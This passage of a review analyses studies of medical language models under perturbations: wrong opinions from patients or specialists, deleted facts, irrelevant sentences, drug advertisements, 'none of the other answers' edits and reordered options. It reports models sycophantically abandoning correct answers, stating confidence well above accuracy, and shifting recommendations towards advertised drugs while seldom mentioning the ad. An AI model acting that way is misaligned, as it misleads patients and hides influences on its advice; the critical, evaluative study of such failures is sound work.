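The fall in accuracy is better evidence of conformity than the share of errors that matched the patient's belief, which Zuo and colleagues also take as a sign of it. That share was more than a third in every model, but each question has three wrong options, so a third of random errors would match. The researchers had also used the wrong option that seemed most plausible as the patient's belief, and a model that made errors would choose that option more often even if it ignored the patient's opinion.

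Lim and colleagues found larger losses in stronger models, while Zuo and colleagues found them in weaker ones. The instruction in Lim's prompts could explain the difference if stronger models follow it more reliably. Stronger models also have more correct answers to lose, which may contribute. If a wrong suggestion changes a fifth of a model's correct answers to wrong ones, a model that starts at 90% loses 18 points and one that starts at 50% loses 10, although both are equally suggestible.

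Newer models still follow wrong suggestions. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes a test with medical images in which a user confidently asserted something false. In that test, two models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, gave up a correct answer in 46% and 59% of trials, respectively.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (October 2026) tested five current models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A wrong diagnosis in the prompt lowered the accuracy of all five, and crediting that diagnosis to a specialist lowered it further, to 35.5% overall. Crediting the specialist multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.92, which would raise a 50% rate of agreement to about 74%. Gemini was the most accurate model when the prompt suggested no diagnosis, but it had one of the largest falls in accuracy, while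 DeepSeek's fall was smaller. When the specialist was wrong, the models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 41 points, so a user could not have recognized a wrong answer by its tone.

### When another doctor's opinion is evidence

A second opinion carries some clinical information, so it can be reasonable for a model to give more weight to an expert's opinion than to a novice's. As an invented example, suppose a model gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an expert then rejects it. If experts reject 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the odds fall to 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.44, which is a 31% chance, and the model should change its answer. If a novice rejects the answer instead, and novices reject 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, the chance falls only to 73%, and the model should keep its answer.

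In the experiments above, the added opinion was always wrong, so any reliance on it counted as a mistake. A model that gave reasonable weight to expert opinion and one that accepted any opinion would both have lost accuracy. Including opinions that were right as often as real experts are would help distinguish the two. This problem matters less for a patient's self-diagnosis, which is weaker evidence, and hardly at all for tone, because a physician's confident phrasing adds little information when the model has the full case.

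### Missing clinical facts

Unlike adding an opinion, deleting a clinical fact may change the right answer, and Lim and colleagues tested it separately. They excluded the 227 MedQA questions that dealt mainly with basic science and had GPT-4o remove one type of information at a time from the remaining questions.

On MedQA, removing the physical examination findings or the test results reduced accuracy most, and removing age, sex and other personal details reduced it least. On the harder Medbullets cases, the history of the symptoms mattered most and personal details came second. The commercial models lost more accuracy than the downloadable ones when key findings were missing. This larger drop is partly encouraging, because a model can lose accuracy this way only if it was using the findings.

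The deletions in Joshi and colleagues' experiment, which caused all four of the drops of more than half in the table, belong here too. The distinction is harder to draw in simulated conversations. Zuo and colleagues told the language model playing their biased patient to play down contrary facts but still mention them, though it may have left some out. The facts seem to have remained in most cases. When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished consultations and chose the answer, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most of the six models, which would have been unlikely if the decisive facts were missing.

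### Sentences with no bearing on the answer

An irrelevant detail is a true or harmless statement that has no bearing on the medical answer. Patients mention many, and software that turns a spoken consultation into notes can add more. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant detail to each MedQA question.

They had GPT-4o write each sentence around a wrong option, such as "heart attack", using the term in a way that had no clinical meaning for the patient. In one version of the test, the term has a non-medical sense, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". In the other, it applies to somebody else, as in "My aunt's fish had a heart attack". The table shows a condensed example of the second kind.

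| Original vignette | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|
| A man of 46 is found drowsy outside his apartment. He smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. His reflexes are weak and his pupils normal. His blood alcohol is 0.04%. What is the likeliest cause? | A man of 46 is found drowsy outside his apartment. He smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. His reflexes are weak and his pupils normal. His blood alcohol is 0.04%. **His aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar.** What is the likeliest cause? |

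The options are low blood sugar, alcohol, cannabis and a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. His blood alcohol is too low to explain his state, which points to the sedative. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar and cited the candy as support. A doctor would want to check his blood sugar because the vignette gives no reading, but the habits of an aunt's friend are no reason to suspect low blood sugar.

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 points when the term had a non-medical meaning and by 1.3 to 17.9 points when it applied to someone else. The averages by type of model were as follows:

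| Type of model | Term in a non-medical sense | Someone else's illness |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Downloadable, general | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Downloadable, medical | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The commercial reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the most resistant. In general, models that scored higher on the original questions lost less accuracy. Medical training made no consistent difference. Of two medical models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Meerkat lost significantly less than the original Llama, while UltraMedical seemed to lose more, though not significantly. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on diagnosis questions but rose by about 2 on legal and ethical questions.

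Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack a doctor's ability to filter out irrelevant details. They report no doctors' scores on the edited questions, so the comparison is an assumption. The candy would probably mislead few doctors, but some of the other distractions might mislead doctors under time pressure.

The exam format may also exaggerate the effect. In another of the published cases, a six-year-old boy has a urinary infection, and the question is what kind of virus caused it. In the added sentence, the patient jokes about a novel with a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o's response described this as a hint and picked the option with single-stranded DNA, while noting that the virus it linked to that option does not usually cause such infections. Looking for hints is a good strategy in a real exam, where nearly every sentence is there for a reason, but it works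 badly with patients because they also mention things that have nothing to do with their illness.

Every added sentence also contained a term from a wrong option, so the test can't show whether the models were distracted by the irrelevant sentence or chose an answer because the text had just mentioned it. In a partial comparison, the researchers added extracts from a medical textbook instead, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Extra text can evidently lower accuracy even when it is medically sound, although the losses were somewhat smaller than with the irrelevant sentences.

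### One more sentence about two patients

In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models between March and May 2026: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model received a short description of two patients, Person A and Person B, who needed the same treatment. It had to give a pair of probabilities showing how strongly it favoured each patient. The instructions were to focus on clinical considerations.

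Person A always had slightly better prospects than Person B. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts one year in full health as one. Treatment had an 85% chance of working for A, so the expected gain was 0.85 × 20 = 17 quality-adjusted life years. For B, the chance was 82.5% or 78.75%, so the expected gain was 16.5 or 15.75.

The researchers then asked again, adding one detail, such as that A was male and B female. They tried eight such contrasts, including income, parenthood, age and caring for a relative. In the main version, the model could see its first answer. In a second version, they asked each question in a fresh conversation.

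When the models could see their first answer, they moved towards B if B was a caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background. They tended to move towards A if B was older. Sex made no meaningful difference in any model. The shifts were typically much smaller in fresh conversations. Results with the first answer visible differed significantly from those in fresh conversations in 16 of 32 combinations of model and contrast, where chance alone would produce one or two. Eleven of the 16 showed a larger move towards B when the first answer was visible. DeepSeek was the exception, because it usually kept to its first answer when it could see it.

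The models' preferences also depended on wording. When the researchers described B as coming from a "disadvantaged" background, or used similarly loaded terms in the other contrasts they reworded, GPT-5-mini switched its preference to B almost every time. GPT-5.2 switched about twice as often as with the original wording on income, but no more often on caregiving.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models treat the added information as more relevant than it is, as if nobody would repeat a question with new information unless it mattered. This resembles how GPT-4o looked for hints in the exam questions. But extra text alone did not shift the answers. They stayed the same when the researchers added only a sentence on whether a case number was odd or even, added a statement that there was no further clinical information, or repeated the question word for word.

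The effect depended on the patients being nearly tied. It shrank when the gap between them grew from 0.5 to 1.25 expected years, and it disappeared at a gap of 5. Some people would defend using a social fact to break such a tie, for example by giving priority to someone who looks after a child. The models were at fault because they departed from their instructions and gave the same fact more or less weight depending on whether an earlier answer was visible.

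### A drug advertisement before the case

The company that runs a chatbot decides whether to give the model an advertisement along with a patient's message, and the patient may not know that the model received one. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to introduce advertising in ChatGPT.

In "Ad-verse Effects" (The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026), a Mount Sinai team led by Mahmud Omar tested whether drug advertisements change the treatments that language models recommend. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that physicians wrote 33 cases, which the researchers gave to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case came either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same.

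The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The advertisement therefore produced a net shift of about one in five answers that would have gone to another drug. The team collected 258,559 answers, so random variation between runs cannot explain the average. The small number of cases is a greater weakness, because the effect may differ for other diseases and drugs.

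The effect varied widely among the models, which were the versions available in February 2026. A French summary of the paper, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), puts the rise at more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect. Two models chose dapagliflozin for a patient with heart failure every time they were shown an advertisement for it, and never otherwise.

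The advertisements often changed the recommendation from one suitable drug to another. Shryock reports that they did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A test that only checked whether each answer followed clinical guidelines could therefore miss the effect, just as overall accuracy can hide flips. The patient might still get a more expensive drug, though the researchers did not study costs or what doctors then prescribed.

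The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the free-text answers examined in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, so their explanations would not have alerted most readers to it. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in the other answers. Since those arguments are claims about the drug, the models may have treated them as medical information, and some of them may have been accurate and relevant.

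The experiment put the advertisement in the model's input, just before the case. If a chatbot service instead displayed the advertisement beside the answer without passing it to the model, it could affect the patient but not the recommendation.

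## Exam questions whose correct answer is replaced by "none of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 lost 9 to 38 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign of pattern matching, or choosing the answer that usually goes with similar wording instead of working it out from the case.

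For five of the six models, the drop in accuracy is too large to be chance. But the edit also makes the questions harder for reasons that have little to do with medicine, and students lose marks on such questions too.

### A question before and after the edit

*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's example, a newborn whose foot turns inwards. The condition usually resolves on its own, so the correct answer is "Reassurance". The table shows a shortened version of the question with invented wrong options.

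| | Original question | Edited question |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A newborn's foot turns inwards. What should the doctor do next? | A newborn's foot turns inwards. What should the doctor do next? |
| A | Put the foot in a cast | Put the foot in a cast |
| B | Operate on the foot | Operate on the foot |
| C | **Reassurance** | **None of the other answers** |
| D | Fit a brace | Fit a brace |

A model can answer both versions if it has learned that the foot will probably straighten by itself. In the edited version, which lacks the reassurance option, it should reject the three treatments and choose "none".

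The edit does not work for every question. For the drowsy man who smelled of alcohol, the best answer was a benzodiazepine. If "none of the other answers" replaced it, a careful doctor might well choose low blood sugar, which the case does not rule out.

Bedi and colleagues therefore had a clinician check all 100 of their edited questions. They used only the 68 in which the clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was correct. They do not say why the other 32 failed.

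A second clinician might have judged some questions differently. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to decide which questions in a general-knowledge exam suited the same edit. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with only 72.4% of them. One unsuitable question asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic form of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option "an embryo" looks close enough to be right. If six of the 68 medical questions had a similar flaw, they could account for the entire drop in accuracy of the model whose accuracy fell least.

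### How much each model lost

Bedi and colleagues ran the models in March and April 2025 and told all of them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 68. The last column is a rough 95% range for the number of questions lost, calculated as if no model correctly answered a changed question after getting the original wrong. Any such gains would widen the range.

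| Model | Original | Edited | Questions lost | Loss in points | Rough range (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 8.8 | 1 to 11 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 16.2 | 5 to 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 | 26.5 | 11 to 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 | 33.8 | 15 to 31 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 | 36.8 | 17 to 33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 38.2 | 18 to 34 |

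The paper's confidence intervals do not fit a set of 68 questions. Every limit is a multiple of 1/74 (2.70%, for example, is 2/74), so the intervals probably come from an earlier set of 74 questions.

Bedi and colleagues call the decline statistically significant even for the two reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1, this depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which they do not report. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If seven got worse and one improved, the net loss would still be six, but the probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The o3-mini decline is significant regardless, because the model had only three wrong answers that could have improved. The order of the last three models is uncertain because their ranges overlap almost completely.

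The paper's text gives the wrong losses for three models. It has 23 questions for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o, but the table has 18, 23 and 25. The table is right, because its losses equal the difference between the scores before and after the edit. The text also describes the losses as the number of questions that were "incorrect", but DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a loss of six and got 11 edited questions wrong.

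Both mistakes affected the news coverage. Dolan repeated the text's figures for Claude and GPT-4o. He also wrote that Llama answered nearly 40 percent more questions incorrectly, but Llama's wrong answers tripled, from 13 to 39. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports all six losses correctly.

### Why a model that reasons might still avoid "none"

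Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" changes the task. A doctor can answer the original question by choosing the best of four options, even while doubting all of them, but answering the edited question requires deciding whether each remaining option is bad enough to reject. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same before and after the edit, so a model that truly reasons should keep its score, but this doesn't follow because the tasks differ.

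Advice on writing medical exams warns against this change. Washington University in St. Louis' *Writing Assessment Questions* explains that a "none of the above" option turns a best-answer question into a true-or-false one, because the test-taker has to compare each option with every possible answer not listed. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* calls the option a problem wherever the answer requires judgement. Boston University's *Best Practices in Multiple Choice Question Writing* (2025) tells the university's medical teachers not to use it.

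Test-takers with exam experience also have a reason to avoid "none". Suppose someone reads the newborn's case and thinks there is a 70% chance that reassurance is right and a 20% chance that a cast is, and that only one in 20 questions with a "none" option leaves out the right answer. "None" then has a weight of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the cast has a weight of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the cast is over five times as likely to be correct. To choose "none", the test-taker would have to think reassurance more than 19 times as likely as a cast.

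This test-taker reasons correctly about the foot but still gets the edited question wrong. A model that does the same is relying on a surface pattern, as Bedi and colleagues suspect, but the pattern is about exam writers' habits. It would not mislead the model when a parent asks about a baby's foot, because the parent gives no list of options.

### Evidence from general-knowledge exams

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) introduced the edit that Bedi and colleagues later applied to medicine. It tested the edit on MMLU, a large public set of exam questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the English questions fell from 66% to 9%, well below the 25% or so expected from random guessing. Ignorance alone is unlikely to produce so low a score, so the model was probably avoiding the "none" option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in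 training that this option is rarely correct.

They also tested the models on a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public. The models lost 50% of their original accuracy on average, compared with 57% on MMLU. They could not have memorised the Spanish exam's questions, so recall of specific questions cannot be the main cause of the loss, though it may explain part of the difference between the two exams.

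Tam and colleagues ran a comparison that Bedi and colleagues did not. They gave 28 models the MMLU questions in three forms: unchanged, with "none of the above" in place of the correct answer, and with "none of the above" in place of a wrong option. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was correct but hardly changed when it was wrong. The models therefore have trouble choosing this option and are not simply confused by its presence.

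The loss was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and then check whether it is listed, but the options in an ethics question often differ only by degree, so it is harder to tell that all of them are wrong. Many medical questions, including the one about the newborn, are similar to the ethics questions because they ask for the most appropriate step.

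The wording of the option also mattered. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose the correct option 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" but only 13% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing and require the same subject knowledge, so the gap supports the view that surface patterns affect the score. It also means that the size of the drop in accuracy depends partly on the phrase the researchers choose.

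Tam and colleagues then trained a small Llama 3 model on questions with a "none" option. With the more effective of two training methods, its accuracy when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. The model had not become much more knowledgeable, so much of the original loss in accuracy must have come from how it handled the option. But when "none" was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% after training, presumably because the model chose "none" too often.

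An earlier paper, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), proposed that models pick whichever option seems least wrong. In its tests, which included medical questions, no model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose "none of the above" more than 48.5% of the time when it was correct. Picking the least wrong option works well in an ordinary best-answer exam, but it leads to errors when the model should reject every option. This could happen if a hospital's software offered a fixed list of diagnoses and the patient had something else.

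None of this shows that the six medical models reasoned well. Bedi and colleagues could have examined their reasoning further, because the models wrote it out. GPT-4o's written reasoning could show whether it misused the options, by saying that the newborn needed no treatment and then choosing the cast, or made a medical error, by arguing that the foot needed a cast. The paper does not report how often each happened.

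### How people do on such questions

Bedi and colleagues did not give the edited questions to doctors, so there is no direct human comparison. Education researchers have studied the "none" option for decades, mostly by testing students in subjects other than medicine. A mathematical analysis, *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, concludes that the option makes questions harder, as nearly all the published experiments have found.

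In a 2014 experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. This drop of about 20 points was larger than either reasoning model's drop in the medical test and smaller than that of any of the other four models.

Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, found a similar drop in scores among 128 German students who answered 30 questions about politics. Students whose test had no "none" option got 75% right. A second group, for whom "none" was the correct answer to 20 questions and a wrong option in the other ten, got 49%. A third group, for whom "none" was correct in ten questions and wrong in 20, got 44%.

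The third group's low score shows a difference between people and models. Tam and colleagues found that models' scores fell little when "none of the other answers" was a wrong option, whereas Klapproth's students chose it so often that it accounted for more than half of their mistakes. The students may have chosen "none" when they were unsure, while the models seem to avoid it, so similar drops in score can have different causes. Klapproth's participants also took the test online, unpaid and unsupervised, which may have encouraged guessing.

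Other experiments found that people avoid "none" too. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) describes one in which people answered trivia questions either in their own words or from a list where "none of the above" was correct. They did better in their own words, so some of them rejected "none" even though they could have produced the answer. A model could likewise reject "none" on an edited medical question whose answer it could have produced.

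In Little's own four experiments, a wrong "none" option made no significant difference to scores. Each experiment also included a few questions for which "none" was correct. Little reports average scores on these of 48% and 59% in the two online experiments, but only 22% and 7% in the two classroom ones. These figures do not measure the effect of the edit, because there were very few of these questions and they differed from the main ones. Still, they show that students who score about two thirds on ordinary questions can do very badly when the answer is "none".

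People who can reason also lose 20 points or more on these questions, so a loss of that size is not enough to show that a model cannot reason. The larger losses of GPT-4o and Llama are still notable, especially because the students started from lower scores and had fewer points to lose. Doctors might lose far less than students, because a doctor who is certain that the newborn needs no treatment can reject the cast without hesitation.

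### Newer models that knew the answer might be missing

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), Afrasyab repeated the test with four newer models and one important change. The instructions told the models that one option might say the correct answer was not listed, and that they should select it if it was the most appropriate response. Afrasyab deleted the correct answer from 100 MedQA questions and 200 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, and added "None of the other answers is correct" as the last option. Reordering the options alone had made little difference to these models.

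The table shows each model's accuracy before the edit, how often it chose a wrong option afterwards, and the resulting drop in accuracy.

| Model | MedQA: right before (%) | MedQA: wrong after (%) | MedQA: loss (points) | MedMCQA: right before (%) | MedMCQA: wrong after (%) | MedMCQA: loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 18 | 10 | 82 | 37.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 12 | 6 | 90 | 40.5 | 30.5 |
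| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 11 | 7 | 86.5 | 30.5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 6 | 2 | 87.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

The losses on MedMCQA were larger for every model. Lower certainty may explain some of this, since all four models also made more mistakes on the unedited MedMCQA questions. It does not explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 scored highest before the edit and lost the most.

On 300 MedQA questions, the models chose a wrong option 8% to 16% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 11 points for Claude, 10 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Gemini and 1 for Grok. Afrasyab also ran a fixed set of 50 questions five times. Claude's share of wrong answers was 26% to 28% across these runs, well above its 18% on the 100 questions. The result hardly changed between runs but did change with the choice of questions, so small differences between the models mean little.

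The range of 6% to 18% on MedQA is not directly comparable with the losses of 9 to 38 points in 2025. Afrasyab's percentages count all wrong answers after the edit, including those to questions the model could not answer before it. By that measure, the 2025 models were wrong on 16% (DeepSeek-R1) to 57% (Llama) of the edited questions. The 2026 models lost 2 to 10 points on the 100 questions by Bedi and colleagues' measure.

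Even with the same measure, the two results are not directly comparable. The hint in Afrasyab's instructions made the test easier, as the paper acknowledges, because it left much less reason to assume that "none" is a decoy. The choice of questions probably made it harder. Afrasyab does not say that a clinician checked whether "none" was correct in each edited question. The clinician in the 2025 experiment confirmed only 68 of 100, and if Afrasyab's MedQA questions were similar, about 32 of them would have had a defensible answer among the remaining options. The four models chose a listed option only 6 to 18 times, so few of these choices may have been real mistakes. Giving the 2026 models the 68 checked questions, with and without the hint, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

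Both experiments are also flawed because "none" was the correct answer to every edited question, so a program that always chose "none" would have scored 100%. Gemini's 94% could reflect careful elimination or a tendency to pick "none" whenever the instructions mention it. A high score like this can come with more mistakes when the right answer is on the list, as happened with Tam and colleagues' trained Llama model. A better test would give the same hint but include some questions where the correct answer is listed and "none" is wrong.

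## Exam questions whose options are reordered

Reordering the options changes an exam question less than replacing its correct answer does, because only the letters in front of the options change. Someone who knows the answer should find it under any letter, but results for language models vary widely. In several experiments accuracy barely changed, while in two it fell by 20 points or more.

### How a letter can outweigh an answer

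*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that Google released in 2025. The question asks which artery of Kiesselbach's plexus, a network of blood vessels in the nose, is not a branch of the external carotid artery. The correct option is in bold.

| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sphenopalatine artery | **Anterior ethmoidal artery** |
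| B | **Anterior ethmoidal artery** | Septal branch of the superior labial artery |
| C | Greater palatine artery | Sphenopalatine artery |
| D | Septal branch of the superior labial artery | Greater palatine artery |
| Model's answer | B (right) | B (wrong) |

The model answered B both times, although option B was a different artery after the reordering. One pair of answers can't show why. The model may favour the letter B, it may have learned B as the answer to this public question, or it may have rated the arteries as about equally likely.

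A model that has to reply with a single letter computes a probability for each of the tokens A, B, C and D. That probability depends on how well the option fits the question, but it can also depend on the letter itself. Suppose that two options have weights of 45 and 40 based on content alone, and that the model multiplies the weight of the option at A by 1.3. With the first option at A, the weights are 58.5 and 40, and the model chooses the first. With the second option at A, they are 45 and 52, and the model chooses the second. If the content weights were 80 and 10, the model would choose the first option in either order, so a preference for a letter is most likely to change the answer when the model is unsure.

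MedGemma-4B favoured option A, choosing it for 45.9% of the MedMCQA questions although it was correct for only 32.2%. When Sadanandan and Behzadan placed three solved examples before each question, the model chose A 76.0% of the time.

### The Microsoft stress tests

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft released a series of stress tests in September 2025 and later published them in Nature Medicine. They tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) and GPT-4o from 2024 on questions that come with a medical image.

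The reordering test used 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, selected because the correct answer depends on the image. Each has five options, so random guessing would get 20%, or 35 questions, right. The models answered with and without the image, and with the options in their original order and in a random new one. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct answers.

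| Model | No image, original order | No image, new order | Image, original order | Image, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 56 | 116 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 58 | 118 | 123 |
| o3 | 66 | 55 | 108 | 112 |
| o4-mini | 59 | 59 | 103 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.71% to 32.00%. With the image, it rose from 66.28% to 70.85%. GPT-4o scored low without the image because it often refused to answer.

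Gu and colleagues conclude that the models used the position or format of the options as a shortcut, and that they relied more on the image once reordering weakened that shortcut. The results for o4-mini fit neither conclusion. Reordering did not change its score without the image and lowered it by six questions with the image.

GPT-5 answered only 10 fewer questions correctly when the options were reordered. As with DeepSeek-R1's loss on the "none" questions, the published totals do not show how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The table gives four possibilities with the same net loss.

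| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 25 | 15 | 15% |
| 45 | 35 | 31% |

A model that is guessing can change many answers between runs. If GPT-5 had guessed afresh each time, with a 35% chance of being right on every question, about 80 answers would have changed between right and wrong, as in the last row. If it mostly repeated its guesses, the drop would be hard to attribute to chance. The drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if 20 or fewer answers changed, and the rise of eight questions with the image would be significant if 12 or fewer changed.

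Gemini and o3 lost a similar number of questions without the image, which makes a real effect more likely. But all the models answered the same questions and may have been given the options in the same new order, so their losses are not independent.

Even if the whole drop is real, the order of the options explains only part of GPT-5's success without the image. GPT-5 originally answered 31 more questions correctly than expected from random guessing, and after reordering it still answered 21 more, a margin that guessing would almost never produce.

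### Replacing the wrong options

In another test, Gu and colleagues kept the 175 questions and their correct answers but replaced one to four of the wrong options. They describe the new options as plausible in one place and weakened in another. The replacements were probably irrelevant to the image, because the models easily ruled them out when given the image. Replacing all four wrong options raised GPT-5's accuracy with the image from 66.28% to 90.86%.

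Without the image, its accuracy fell with each replacement and ended at 20.00%, the same as random guessing. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini also ended between 17% and 20%. A few of the intermediate percentages cannot come from a single run on 175 questions (24.27% would be 42.5 questions), but the pattern does not depend on them.

This result helps to explain how the models had beaten random guessing. If they had memorised the answer to each question, they should still have chosen it, since neither the question nor the answer had changed. They more likely found clues in the original set of options. For instance, if four of five options are skin infections and the fifth is a tumour, a test-taker might guess that the tumour is filler. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in text-only exams, where some large models chose the correct one of four options more than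 half the time without seeing the question.

Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". Without the image, this raised GPT-5's accuracy to 42.86% and Gemini's to 45.71%, though o3's fell slightly. Some increase is expected, because a random guesser who never picks "unknown" would improve from 20% to 25%. But counting the higher accuracy as better performance is odd, because "unknown" is arguably the most honest choice when the answer depends on a missing image.

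The other stress tests mostly changed the images rather than the options. Removing the image from a broader set of 743 questions from the same journal lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.89% to 67.56%. On 1,141 questions from the medical journal JAMA, it fell only from 86.59% to 82.91%, but clinicians judged that most of these questions can be answered from the text. When the researchers replaced the image with one that supported a wrong option, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.33% to 51.67%. They interpret this as reliance on learned associations between images and answers. The new images may also have been harder to read, which would lower accuracy even without such reliance.

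### Small changes and very large ones

Four newer models showed no detectable loss of accuracy on MedQA when the options were reordered. Afrasyab reordered the options of 100 questions and compared each model's two answers to the same question. Across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only 4 of 400 answers went from right to wrong, and 7 went from wrong to right, four of them from GPT-5.5. On a set of 300 questions, no model's accuracy moved by more than 0.7 points.

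The same four models each answered three to five fewer questions correctly when the options of 200 MedMCQA questions were reordered. None of these losses is statistically significant alone. The drop in all four hints at a small real effect, but the scores of four independent models would also all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

Two older models were equally steady on average. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about writing harder wrong options, but it also reports the effect of order on six sets of medical questions, with each test run three times. Reordering the original options raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 66.70% to 67.02% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 47.11% to 47.75%. Results on single question sets moved by up to two points in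 either direction. The harder wrong options lowered average accuracy by 10 points for DeepSeek and 11 for Qwen.

Xu, Gao and colleagues got very different results in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), an audit of written reasoning. As a side check, they reordered the answer options in 200 questions from each of three exams and gave the questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 32.0% on MedQA, from 69.5% to 42.5% on MedMCQA and from 86.0% to 41.0% on the medical part of MMLU. It chose the option with the same content before and after reordering in only 28.5% to 46.5% of cases. Two random choices would match 25% of the time.

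Sadanandan and Behzadan reported similar results for MedGemma-4B in March 2026. They reordered the answer options in all 4,183 questions in one part of MedMCQA. The model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% after a random shuffle and to 20.2% when every option moved along by one place. The average flip rate across four kinds of reordering was 59.1%.

| Experiment | Models and release year | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
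|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, no image | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini (2025) | 175 image questions | −6.3 to 0 |
| Gu and colleagues, with image | The same four | The same 175 | −3.4 to +4.6 |
| Afrasyab | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 100 from MedQA | −1 to +4 |
| Afrasyab | The same four | 200 from MedMCQA | −2.5 to −1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | Six medical sets | +0.3 and +0.6 |
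| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 200 from each of three exams | −45 to −27 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B (2025) | 4,183 from MedMCQA | −27.4 to −20.3 when all options could move |

### Why a new order should not be much harder

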